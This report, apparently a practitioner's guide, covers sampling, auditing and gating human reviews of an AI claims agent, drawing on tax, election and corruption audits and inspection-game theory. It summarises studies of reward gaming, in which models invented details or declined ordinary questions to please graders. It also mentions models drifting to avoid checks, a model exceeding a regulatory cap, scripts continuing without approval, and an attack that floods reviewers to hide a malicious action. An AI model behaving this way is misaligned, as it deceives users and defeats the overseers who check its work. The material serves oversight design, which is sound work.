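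The claims office could use the same idea before it closes its monthly accounts. The agent writes 20,000 internal records a month, which staff can still correct until then. Say the office will close the accounts if it has good evidence that fewer than 2% of the records are wrong, and it expects about 0.5%. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and updates it after each random audit:

- a sound record multiplies the score by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015;
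- a wrong record multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25.

The clerks stop and accept the records when the score reaches 20. If 2% or more of the records are wrong, they accept them at most 5% of the time, however often they check the score. They stop after 198 audits if they find no errors, and after 290 if they find one. If they catch only 60% of errors, the office should use detectable error rates of 1.2% and 0.3% instead, and the clerks then need to audit 331 records without finding an error before they stop.

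When the score stays low, the office can't check everything as election officials do, because 20,000 reviews would take 200 days. It could repair the agent and have it redo the records before starting a new audit. The office also needs original documents to compare the records with. According to *RiLACS* (2021), the guarantee in elections likewise depends on a trustworthy paper record of the votes.

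### Tax audits that find errors and measure them

The IRS chooses most of its audits by predicted underpayment. For years it also audited about 15,000 returns chosen at random within groups, so that it could estimate total unpaid tax. Random audits recover less money and burden people who have done nothing wrong. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests whether one set of audits can both recover money and estimate total unpaid tax.

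Adaptive bin sampling starts with a model that predicts how much unpaid tax an audit would find. It then groups returns with similar predictions and samples more heavily from the groups with high predictions. Every return has some chance of selection, so the results can be weighted like those of the scored queue.

The researchers tested the method on past random audits from 2006 to 2014, treating them as the whole population. Each year, software chose 600 returns from more than 10,000.

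| How the software chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, plus some random returns | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

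The last three methods found similar amounts of money, given the uncertainty. Adaptive bin sampling had almost no bias, but its individual estimates varied widely. Its typical error, which combines bias and spread, was about 25%, compared with 19% for the highest predictions alone and 10% for the mixed approach. The mixed approach came closest because a model used all the audits to predict the results for everyone else.

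Henderson and colleagues still consider such model-based estimates unacceptable for many public agencies, because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. But a private company could reasonably use a model for its regular estimate and occasionally check that estimate against one based on the random reviews alone.

The IRS has since tried using AI to draw its random sample. In a pilot for tax year 2019, AI chose half of 8,000 returns and the traditional method chose the other half. The data were still incomplete in October 2023. The agency expected to audit only about 4,000 returns a year from then on, compared with 14,200 in 2015. According to GAO, the smaller sample may make it harder to estimate what examiners miss, because the calculation generally needs at least 15 similar returns from each examiner. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS research group has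 lost 63 employees who worked on AI.

### Rare disasters and clustered errors

Random audits are a poor defence against rare disasters. If one step in 100,000 leaks the customer database, the claims office can expect a leak about every 25 working days. The day's sample has a 2.5% chance of including that step, and if it does, the clerk has a 60% chance of noticing the problem. The audit therefore finds 1.5% of leaks, and it finds them after the data has gone.

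The sample-size formulas also assume that each audit provides independent information. Errors cluster within runs, so a second step from a run often reveals less than a step from a different run. Stevenson gives a correction for samples taken in groups:

design effect = 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*,

where *b* is the number of items from each group and *ρ* measures how similar items in a group are, from 0 to 1. In one example, an aid project wants to know how many households still use the stoves it gave them. With 75 households in each village and *ρ* = 0.2, the design effect is 15.8. The project has to survey 96 villages, or 7,200 households, to learn as much as it would from about 450 independent ones.

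If the claims office audits ten steps from each of ten claims, and *ρ* is again 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 100 audits provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. Taking one step from each of 100 claims avoids this loss, but a clerk may have to read most of a claim to judge a single step.

The office also can't tell from a sample of single steps how many claims went wrong. The pipeline's 21.5 daily errors would affect about 19 claims if they were independent, but only about four if they came in groups of five. To find out, the office has to choose whole runs at random and have clerks read each one from start to finish. Each of the 299 audits needed at a 1% rate would then cover a whole claim, for a total of nearly 12,000 steps. But clerks could also notice harm caused by a combination of steps.

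## Choosing reviews when the system can respond to them

The earlier calculations assume that errors are accidents unaffected by the review rule. For example, the claims agent might misread 12 damaged crates as 21 whether or not a clerk will check the form. But some behaviour does depend on the rule. A customer who notices that nobody questions small claims may exaggerate the next one. An agent's behaviour can also change, without any intention to cheat, if its developer trains it on whatever passes review.

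In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to earn high marks from one of two grader models, neither of which could check facts. One grader gave higher marks for confident detail, and the other for signs of diligence. Models trained with the first grader invented details in 97% to 100% of answers about laws, novels and companies that don't exist. The two kinds of model trained with the second left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. If the claims office trained its agent on clerks' approvals, and clerks tended to approve confident summaries, the agent would probably learn to write confident summaries whether or not the refunds were right.

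In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour only when training makes that behaviour more likely. The model doesn't have to reason about rewards, so theories about inspecting people can be useful for training models even if the models have no motives.

### When cheating stops paying

The theory of inspection games began with arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of events, such as seismic signals that might come from banned nuclear tests. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), covers later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

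In the simplest version, someone who follows the rules gains nothing extra. An undetected violation gains them *g*, and a detected one costs them *b*. The chance of detection, *q*, is the chance of an inspection multiplied by the inspector's catch rate. On average, a violation then gains

(1 − *q*)*g* − *qb*,

which is negative once *q* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *b*). Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for a state that is deciding whether to break a treaty.

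Suppose a customer can gain $100 by exaggerating a claim but would lose $900 if a clerk noticed, perhaps because the company would close their account. In units of $100, *g* is 1 and *b* is 9, so the threshold is 10%. A perfect inspector has to check 10% of claims, and one who catches half of the exaggerations has to check 20%. The clerks, who catch 60%, have to check 17%, and reviewers with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers would have to check 74%. A reviewer who catches fewer than one exaggeration in ten can't make cheating unprofitable even by checking every claim.

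Averted loss grows steadily with each review, but deterrence in this model starts abruptly, when checks become frequent enough to make cheating unprofitable. If clerks check 10% of claims, a customer who cheats still gains $40 on average (0.94 × $100 − 0.06 × $900). If they check 17%, the customer loses about $2. Real customers differ in what they could lose and in how well they guess the odds, so cheating would decline more gradually.

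Repeated audits are better at finding lasting faults than at deterring separate acts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices 80% of the faults in them. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a particular fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three. But a customer who exaggerates a new claim every month decides again each time whether to do it. If the office reviews 10% of claims, it would probably catch the customer eventually, but each exaggeration would still have been worth the risk.

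Software can raise the chance of detection, but only if people have time to act on what it finds. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) warn that partial investment in AI monitoring can cause congestion instead of deterrence. If new software flagged 300 claims a day instead of 100, and clerks could still review only 100, each flagged claim's chance of review would fall to one in three.

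### Keeping up reviews that find nothing

Avenhaus applies the theory to ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. A passenger gains nothing by travelling without a ticket once the chance of a check reaches the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, for example, that chance is 5%.

Some passengers still cheat in this model because the transport company also responds to them. If everyone paid, checks would bring in no fines, and a company that compared fines with the cost of checking would stop. Passengers would then stop paying. At equilibrium, the share of passengers who cheat equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, which is 2.5% for a €1.50 check and a €60 fine. Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar problem in training one model to audit another. Stronger penalties deter bad answers but also reduce the auditor's incentive to check.

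An inspector can avoid this by committing to a review rate in advance. The claims office would have to continue its random reviews even after two months without finding an exaggerated claim, because the reviews may be deterring such claims.

The office can announce the inspection rate but should keep the selection secret. Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use in ten days, and somebody is considering a single violation with *g* = 1 and *b* = 9. If that person can't tell whether the inspection has already happened, the inspector can pick the day at random. Each day then has a 10% chance of inspection, which is just enough to remove the expected profit.

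If the person being inspected can see the inspector arrive, they can wait for the visit and then cheat safely. The inspector should then give each of the first nine days a 1-in-19 chance of the visit and the last day the remaining 10/19, according to a formula in von Stengel (2014), *Recursive Inspection Games*. The person being inspected can still expect to gain 9/19, or 47%, of what an undetected violation is worth.

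An office that did all its random reviews in the morning would have the same weakness every afternoon. Its software should spread the selections over the whole day, and nobody outside the review team should be able to see how many reviews are left.

### More reviews where cheating pays more

A rule to review every refund above $500 gives customers a reason to claim $499. Giving every refund the same chance of review removes that incentive, but it uses many reviews on claims where cheating would gain little. A better rule gives every refund some chance of review and increases that chance with the amount at stake. Avenhaus reports, from work on arms control, that inspectors have to put more effort where violations are more profitable, and that violations also concentrate there.

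Suppose the office's 100 daily claims fall into three groups, and a customer whom the clerks catch loses $900 in each.

| Possible gain from exaggerating | Claims a day | Chance of detection needed | Chance of review needed, at a 60% catch rate | Reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 60 | 1.1% | 1.8% | 1.1 |
| $100 | 30 | 10% | 16.7% | 5.0 |
| $900 | 10 | 50% | 83.3% | 8.3 |

The weighted plan takes about 14 reviews a day, while reviewing all claims at the rate needed for the largest ones would take 83. These are break-even figures, so the office would want to do slightly more reviews, especially if its catch rate is uncertain.

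### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

The best test of whether people respond to a coming audit is a field experiment reported in *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007). It covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Before construction began, officials in randomly chosen villages learned that government auditors would certainly examine their project. The other villages faced the usual audit probability of about 4%.

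To measure theft without relying on the auditors, Olken had engineers dig samples from the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used, while surveyors collected local prices and wages. Missing spending was the difference between the cost estimated from this data and the cost in the village's accounts. For the main road materials and labour, it was 27.7% in the ordinary villages and 19.2% in those expecting an audit. Most versions of the analysis show a fall of eight or nine percentage points, though one shows about five.

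The threat of an audit seems to have caused the fall. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for a first visit.

Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that were certain to be audited. Auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, which rarely prove theft, so a penalty was much less likely than an audit. Olken's estimates imply that only about 6% would be missing where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose from exposure.

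Some of the corruption may also have shifted to hiring, since auditors examined the accounts and the construction but not who got the jobs. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project head 14 points more likely. The average household had a 30% chance of getting such work. Officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well, but Olken finds more support for favouritism. If the claims office reviewed only refunds, it might see more exaggeration in requests for replacement goods, so every kind of payment or benefit needs some chance of review.

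One form of review can also weaken another. Olken had invited more residents of some villages to the meetings where officials explained their spending. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalyzed the experiment and found that the invitations reduced missing spending in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. It argues that people make less effort to monitor a project when they expect a credible audit. A clerk might likewise read a refund less carefully if a supervisor will check it later.

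### Random audits in Brazil

Since 2003, Brazil's government has used public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends one or two weeks checking how the municipality used federal money. The chance of selection averaged 1.3% per lottery, but over a mayor's four-year term it ranged from 8.6% to 26.4%, depending on the state.

Municipalities were chosen for audit at random, so Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, could compare those undergoing a first audit with those audited before. Corruption was about 8% lower in the second group, although both groups had faced the same odds of selection. The researchers think mayors were unsure how likely audits were and revised their estimates after experiencing one. News of other audits had a similar effect, as one more audit in a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption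 by 7.5% in places with local media.

A past audit also made later legal action against a municipality 20% more likely. Using a model, the researchers attribute 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of such consequences. They also tested whether mayors had learned to hide corruption better, and found no evidence that they had.

The audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as badly completed documents or poorly stored food. This fits the distinction between violations and accidents, since a mayor can decide to stop stealing but can't simply decide to stop making mistakes. Most errors in the claims pipeline are mistakes of this kind.

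### What could deter an AI agent

Review can deter a system only if the system anticipates the review and has something to lose. Rejecting a refund penalizes the claims agent only if the office uses the rejection to change the agent, for example through training. Without a penalty, *b* is zero and the threshold *g*/(*g* + *b*) is 100%, so even in theory only certain detection would remove the gain from a violation.

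In another part of their study, Wang and colleagues applied a penalty during training. Graders more accurate than the original ones checked a random share of the model's answers. Their score replaced the original, and the model was penalized if the original had been much too high. The researchers varied how often the checks happened and adjusted the size of the penalty to keep the expected penalty constant. Other models then judged how often the trained model's answers were better than those it gave before this training.

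| Share of answers checked | Size of the fine | Answers judged better than before |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

A classic economic theory of crime predicts that all three combinations of checks and fines should deter equally well, but frequent small fines worked better, partly because a few very large ones made the training erratic. Checking 5% of answers without a fine gave 68.0%, so the better marks explain only part of the improvement.

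The researchers also tried targeted checks of answers that the original grader marked much higher than a second grader did. This gave the best result of any partial checking, 73.1%, but it checked 8.2% of answers instead of the planned 5%. Random selection did about as well per check. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for a targeted check, which might mean training had begun to favour answers that avoided it. The difference from random checking could be due to chance.

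These models had 1 to 2 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind leading agents, and they wrote single answers instead of carrying out long tasks. Software did all the checking. Training involved about 307,000 answers, so even the 2% rate meant about 6,100 checks, which would use the claims office's whole review budget for 61 days. The 20% rate would use it for more than 600 days.

The study is evidence that training can push a model towards whatever its grader rewards, and that checks during training can partly correct this. Models can also respond to a rule without further training, though not consistently. *Oversight is Not Compliance* tested language models as pricing agents under a regulatory cap. GPT-5.4 mini stayed just under the cap, while another model exceeded it. Neither study tested whether an agent in ordinary use makes fewer errors because a person might review its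 work. Researchers also study deliberate misbehaviour by models, but mostly under conditions designed to produce or reveal it, so the results don't show how common it is in everyday work.

Until the office has evidence that its own agent responds to review, it should count only the errors that its clerks stop. But even an audit after the money has gone may deter customers, because they can learn about it and could lose their accounts.

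The office could test both effects. It could tell a random half of its customers that clerks check some claims and, separately, mention possible review in the agent's instructions for a random half of runs. Clerks would have to audit all the groups at the same rate, without knowing which group a claim belongs to. Otherwise, a group audited more often could appear to have more errors because clerks had looked at more of its claims.

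## Dividing one day's reviews among the four methods

The claims office can do 100 reviews a day, so each review it uses for deterrence or measurement leaves one fewer for its gates. The simplest way to compare the methods is to give each one all 100 reviews. The office's numbers are again invented. Without reviews, it expects to lose $1,850 a day on reversible steps and $15,000 on irreversible ones, for a total of $16,850 over 4,000 steps.

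### What 100 reviews avert under each method

| Where the 100 reviews go | Calculation | Loss averted per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random steps, after they have run | 100 × ($1,850 / 4,000) × 0.6 | $28 |
| Random steps, before they run | 100 × ($16,850 / 4,000) × 0.6 | $253 |
| Each of the day's 100 finished runs | $1,850 × 0.3 | $555 |
| A random third of the irreversible steps | $15,000 × 1/3 × 0.6 | $3,000 |
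| The third of the irreversible steps with the highest risk scores | $15,000 × 0.8 × 0.6 | $7,200 |

Clerks catch 60% of errors, except in finished runs, where the table assumes they catch 30% because they have to cover 40 steps in the time they would otherwise spend on one. The last row assumes that the riskiest third contains 80% of the errors. If it contained two-thirds of them, as assumed earlier, that row's figure would be $6,000.

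The day's reviews cost $400, so reviewing steps picked at random from all steps costs more than the losses it prevents, even if the reviews happen before the steps run. The office can justify these reviews only by what it learns from them.

Ranking the methods by the number of errors caught would give a different order. Reviews of finished runs catch 5.6 errors a day, compared with 1.4 for the scored gates, but they avert only a thirteenth as much loss. An office that rewarded its clerks for the number of errors they found would push them towards errors that cause little loss.

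### What would change the order

For gates before irreversible steps, the averted loss is $15,000 × the share of errors that reach a clerk × the catch rate.

| Share of errors that reach a clerk | 13.6% catch rate | 30% catch rate | 60% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third (random gates, or a score that has stopped working) | $680 | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| 80% (a working score) | $1,632 | $3,600 | $7,200 |
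| All (clerks review all 300 steps) | $2,040 | $4,500 | $9,000 |

Reviewing all 300 steps averts more loss than scoring if the catch rate stays above 48%, because 0.48 × $15,000 = $7,200. But the same staff would have a third as long for each review. In the earlier example with seeded errors, the catch rate fell to 40% at 140 reviews a day, so this office has little reason to expect 48% at 300. The score is useful mainly because the office is short of reviewers. If it hired enough people to keep the rate at 60%, the extra 200 reviews would cost $800 and avert another $1,800 in losses.

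Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites an experiment in which sending people only the cases a monitor had flagged, instead of every case, raised the detection rate by about 15% at a false alarm rate of 1%. The experiment tested covert misbehaviour by agents, so the gain could be quite different for misread claim forms.

A low catch rate doesn't change the ranking of the methods if it applies to all of them. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the scored gates avert $1,632 instead of $7,200, and the amount averted by the random gates falls in proportion. The ranking can change if clerks do worse on some steps than on others. For example, if the score selects mostly complicated files and clerks catch fewer than 25% of the errors in them, random gates with a 60% catch rate would avert more than the scored gates.

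If the score stops working altogether, the $7,200 falls to $3,000, the same as for random gates. It can fall further if customers learn what the score is based on, because the queue may then contain less than a third of the errors.

Reviewing the plan for each claim could prevent any loss that begins in a bad plan, whether the step that causes it is reversible or not. At a 60% catch rate, 100 plan reviews prevent $16,850 × 0.6 = $10,110 in losses, multiplied by the share of losses that begin in a bad plan. Plan reviews beat random gates if that share is above about 30%, and scored gates if it is above about 71%. The office would have to trace its own failures to find the share. But it rarely has to choose between plan reviews and gates, because one review of a changed plan can cover many claims.

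Reviews of finished runs would overtake random gates if an ordinary error cost more than about $540 instead of $100, and scored gates if it cost more than about $1,300.

### The price of checking the score

Each review in the scored queue averts an average of $72 in losses, so turning ten of them into random audits costs the office $720 a day. Over 30 working days, the office gets 300 audits of irreversible steps whose scores kept them out of the queue.

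If the clerks used to catch 39 errors in 30 days with the other 90 daily reviews and now catch 16, you can't tell why from the queue alone.

| What has happened | Errors caught in the scored queue | Errors expected in 300 random audits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 39 | 0.7 |
| The score has stopped working | 16 | 1.8 |
| The agent makes 58% fewer errors | 16 | 0.3 |

If the random audits find two or more errors, the score has probably failed. The audits would find that many 54% of the time if the score had failed, but only 4% of the time if the agent had improved. Finding none is weaker evidence that the agent has improved, because a failed score would still produce a clean sample about one time in six. The clerks may also have become less careful, which seeded errors would reveal.

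A failed score costs the office $4,200 a day. At $720 a day, a year of audits pays for itself only if it shortens such failures by a total of about 43 working days, which is a lot to expect. The office can lower the cost of the audits by giving up the ten lowest-scoring reviews instead of ten typical ones, and by doing the random reviews before the steps run. In the earlier example of the scored queue, these changes cut the cost to about $150 a day. The audits would then pay for themselves if they shortened failures by a total of about nine working days a year.

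### An order for the decisions

The methods work best together, and each decision affects how many reviews remain for the next.

1. **Make steps reversible, or remove them.** The warehouse holds damaged goods for 30 days, which saves $4,000 a day and uses no reviews. The office also blocks anything the agent never needs to do.
2. **Put a gate before every irreversible step that still causes a large loss.** After the change at the warehouse, these are the 200 daily refunds and letters.
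3. **If the gates need more reviews than the clerks can do, rank the steps by averted loss.** Steps below the cut-off go through an automated check or wait. Running them unchecked is a decision to accept the loss, and a manager should make it explicitly.
4. **Keep about a tenth of the reviews random.** Software should choose them unpredictably and include kinds of step that nobody has scored.
5. **Add checkpoints where redoing work is expensive.** In a 40-step claim there is little to redo, so the office only reviews the plan when it changes.

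| Stage | Expected daily loss |
|---|---|
| No reviews or other controls | $16,850 |
| The warehouse holds goods for 30 days | $12,850 |
| Clerks also review 100 of the 200 refunds and letters, chosen at random | $9,850 |
| The score chooses the 100 instead, and they contain 80% of the errors | $8,050 |
| Ten of the 100 become random audits | $8,530 |

These figures leave out the cost of storage and reviews. The loss falls by half, and holding the goods contributes nearly as much to that reduction as all the reviews combined.

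A gate also has to stop actions that nobody has approved. Jarmak built a queue for decisions that only a person was supposed to make, but an audit found that some scripts continued without approval when a component was missing. The claims office should reject a test refund on a copy of its system and confirm that no payment goes out, then repeat the test with the approval software switched off.

The choice of ranking matters most when reviews are scarce. In the benchmark by Park and colleagues, which contained 360 wrong answers, ranking by review value instead of risk raised the number of correctable errors found from about 4 to 35 when the budget covered 5% of answers, and from about 107 to 160 when it covered 40%. Ranking by value still did better 84% of the time even when the researchers shifted their correctability estimates at random by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

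Some software companies already combine these layers. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who block the most dangerous commands and leave routine ones to Claude Code's automated check. One of them approves the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they are sent. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. Anthropic published these accounts to promote its product, and they include no error rates. They show that people can work this way, but not how much harm it prevents.

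### When to hand a gate to software

An automated check can examine all 300 irreversible steps, so it averts more loss than the scored gates if it stops over 48% of the errors. The share it stops depends heavily on the work. With the 17% miss rate and 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code's check, it would avert $12,450 a day and stop about one sound step. With the miss rate of about 70% and false alarm rate of about 32% measured on ambiguous requests, it would avert only $4,500 a day and stop 95 sound steps.

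If clerks can release any step it stops, and they let through 40% of errors as usual, the share of errors stopped falls from 83% to 50%, and most of the advantage over the scored gates disappears. Releasing a blocked refund should therefore require new evidence, such as a photograph of the damage.

The office can hand a gate over to software once the software has caught more of the same seeded errors than the clerks did, provided that it stops few sound steps and the company could withstand the harm from a missed error. The last condition matters even when the software is much better than people. Anthropic's automated check was far better than people at stopping dangerous commands, but the company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

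### When to slow the pipeline

If neither people nor software can check a step well enough, the remaining option is to run fewer steps. Reid and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's load by risk level and time period. When the load exceeds the cap, the system has to add a delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

A step is worth holding for review if the delay costs less than the loss the review would prevent, minus the review's $4 cost. For a typical step in the scored queue, that limit is $68. Holding steps works for a single busy day, but if more arrive every day than can be reviewed, the queue keeps growing.

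Hiring may not keep up either. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that hiring increases review capacity linearly at best, while the work can grow at a compound rate. Suppose the number of claims grows by 10% a month, and each month the office adds capacity for ten more reviews a day. The office could then review 33% of irreversible steps at the start, 23% after a year and 12% after two. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes pricing review capacity, so that anyone may submit work but not necessarily have it processed at once.

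A limit on submissions also makes it harder to overwhelm reviewers on purpose. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones, and a reviewer who starts to tire after 25 reviews. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When the guard sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. With enough harmless actions, the attack succeeded in both cases, so the claims office should limit how many claims one customer can submit in a day.

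Medical laboratories have legal limits on human review. US rules quoted by ASCT (2012) allow one person to examine at most 100 slides of cells in 24 hours, and forbid laboratories from using that number as a target. Each person also has an individual limit based on their performance, which a supervisor reassesses at least every six months. Proposed revisions from the Wadsworth Center (2026) give a lower limit for New York State of 80 gynaecological slides in a working day of at least eight hours.

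Laboratories also recheck work that seemed fine. An earlier proposal from the Wadsworth Center (2016) required them to re-examine at least 10% of the slides that staff had judged negative, using a random selection that included higher-risk patients. These rechecks counted towards the workload limit of whoever did them. The claims office should likewise count audits and seeded errors towards a clerk's limit, because a clerk who does 100 gate reviews and then 20 audits has done 120 reviews.

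Such limits can become outdated. The ASCT comment notes that the 100-slide limit predates automated screening and asks for flexibility as technology changes. The claims office should remeasure its own limit whenever the software changes how long a review takes.

### When to change the split

The office should decide in advance which measurements will lead to a change, since it is easy to explain away an inconvenient result.

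| What the office measures | What it probably means | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks catch fewer seeded errors | They have too many reviews or too little time | Lower the daily limit |
| The scored queue contains fewer errors, but random audits find as many as before or more | The score is getting worse | Choose gates at random until someone repairs it |
| Random audits find errors in a kind of step that nobody reviews | The step table is wrong or out of date | Estimate that row again and recalculate its averted loss |
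| Steps wait longer each week | More work arrives than clerks can review | Slow the pipeline or add reviewers |
| Staff reverse more of the work that clerks approved | Clerks are approving errors | Keep the gates and test the catch rate |
| The agent gets a new model or tool | Earlier error rates may no longer apply | Restore the gates and measure again |

When the score has failed, choosing gates at random averts $3,000, the same as choosing them by score. Random choice also gives the office an unbiased estimate of the error rate for irreversible steps.

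For the first row, Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what reviewers catch with plenty of time and under their normal load. If clerks catch 75% of seeded errors with plenty of time and 60% under their normal load, a lighter load could recover up to 15 percentage points. If they catch 60% in both cases, the office would do better to improve the evidence on their screens. Reid and colleagues also recommend leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that they keep the skills needed for reviewing.

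### Relaxing a gate

The usual argument for removing a gate is that it hasn't stopped anything for a long time. By the rule of three, *n* reviews without an error suggest that clerks would find errors in fewer than 3/*n* of steps. The gate stops being worthwhile once that rate, multiplied by the loss, falls below the cost of a review, so the number of clean reviews needed is

*n* = 3 × loss / cost of a review.

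For a refund, that is 3 × $5,000 / $4 = 3,750 clean reviews, or about 38 working days of reviewing every refund. For an ordinary reversible step, it is 75 clean reviews.

The catch rate isn't in the formula, so a clerk who approves everything will also reach 3,750. Reaching it shows that the reviews aren't worth $4 each, but not that the refunds are correct. If seeded errors show that clerks still catch 60%, fewer than 0.13% of refunds are wrong and the office can relax the gate. If they catch only 5%, up to 1.6% of refunds could be wrong, at an average cost of $80 each, and the gate needs a better reviewer, human or automated.

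Some gates should probably never be removed. If an error could cost $5 million, the formula requires 3.75 million clean reviews, which would take 150 years at 100 per working day. Jarmak likewise recommends permanent human approval for irreversible actions that could do widespread damage, no matter how good the agent's record is.

For other actions, Jarmak suggests giving the agent more freedom one kind of action at a time. Hundreds of successful restarts of a service are not evidence that the agent can safely change passwords. The record for each kind of action should include requests that people rejected, edited or left unanswered, because counting only completed actions leaves out the failures.

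Jarmak cites a practitioner's proposal to let an agent act alone once people approve about 95% of its requests unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports that figure. In the claims office, where 99% of refunds are correct, a 95% threshold would be far too low and would remove gates that each avert $30 in losses. If the approval rate rises while staff reverse more of the approved work, that is a reason to keep the gate.

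When the record justifies a change, the office can review a random half of refunds before they go out, then drop to a random tenth and stay at that level permanently. At each stage it should keep seeding errors and counting reversals. It should restart the count when the agent gets a new model, because the old record came from a different system.
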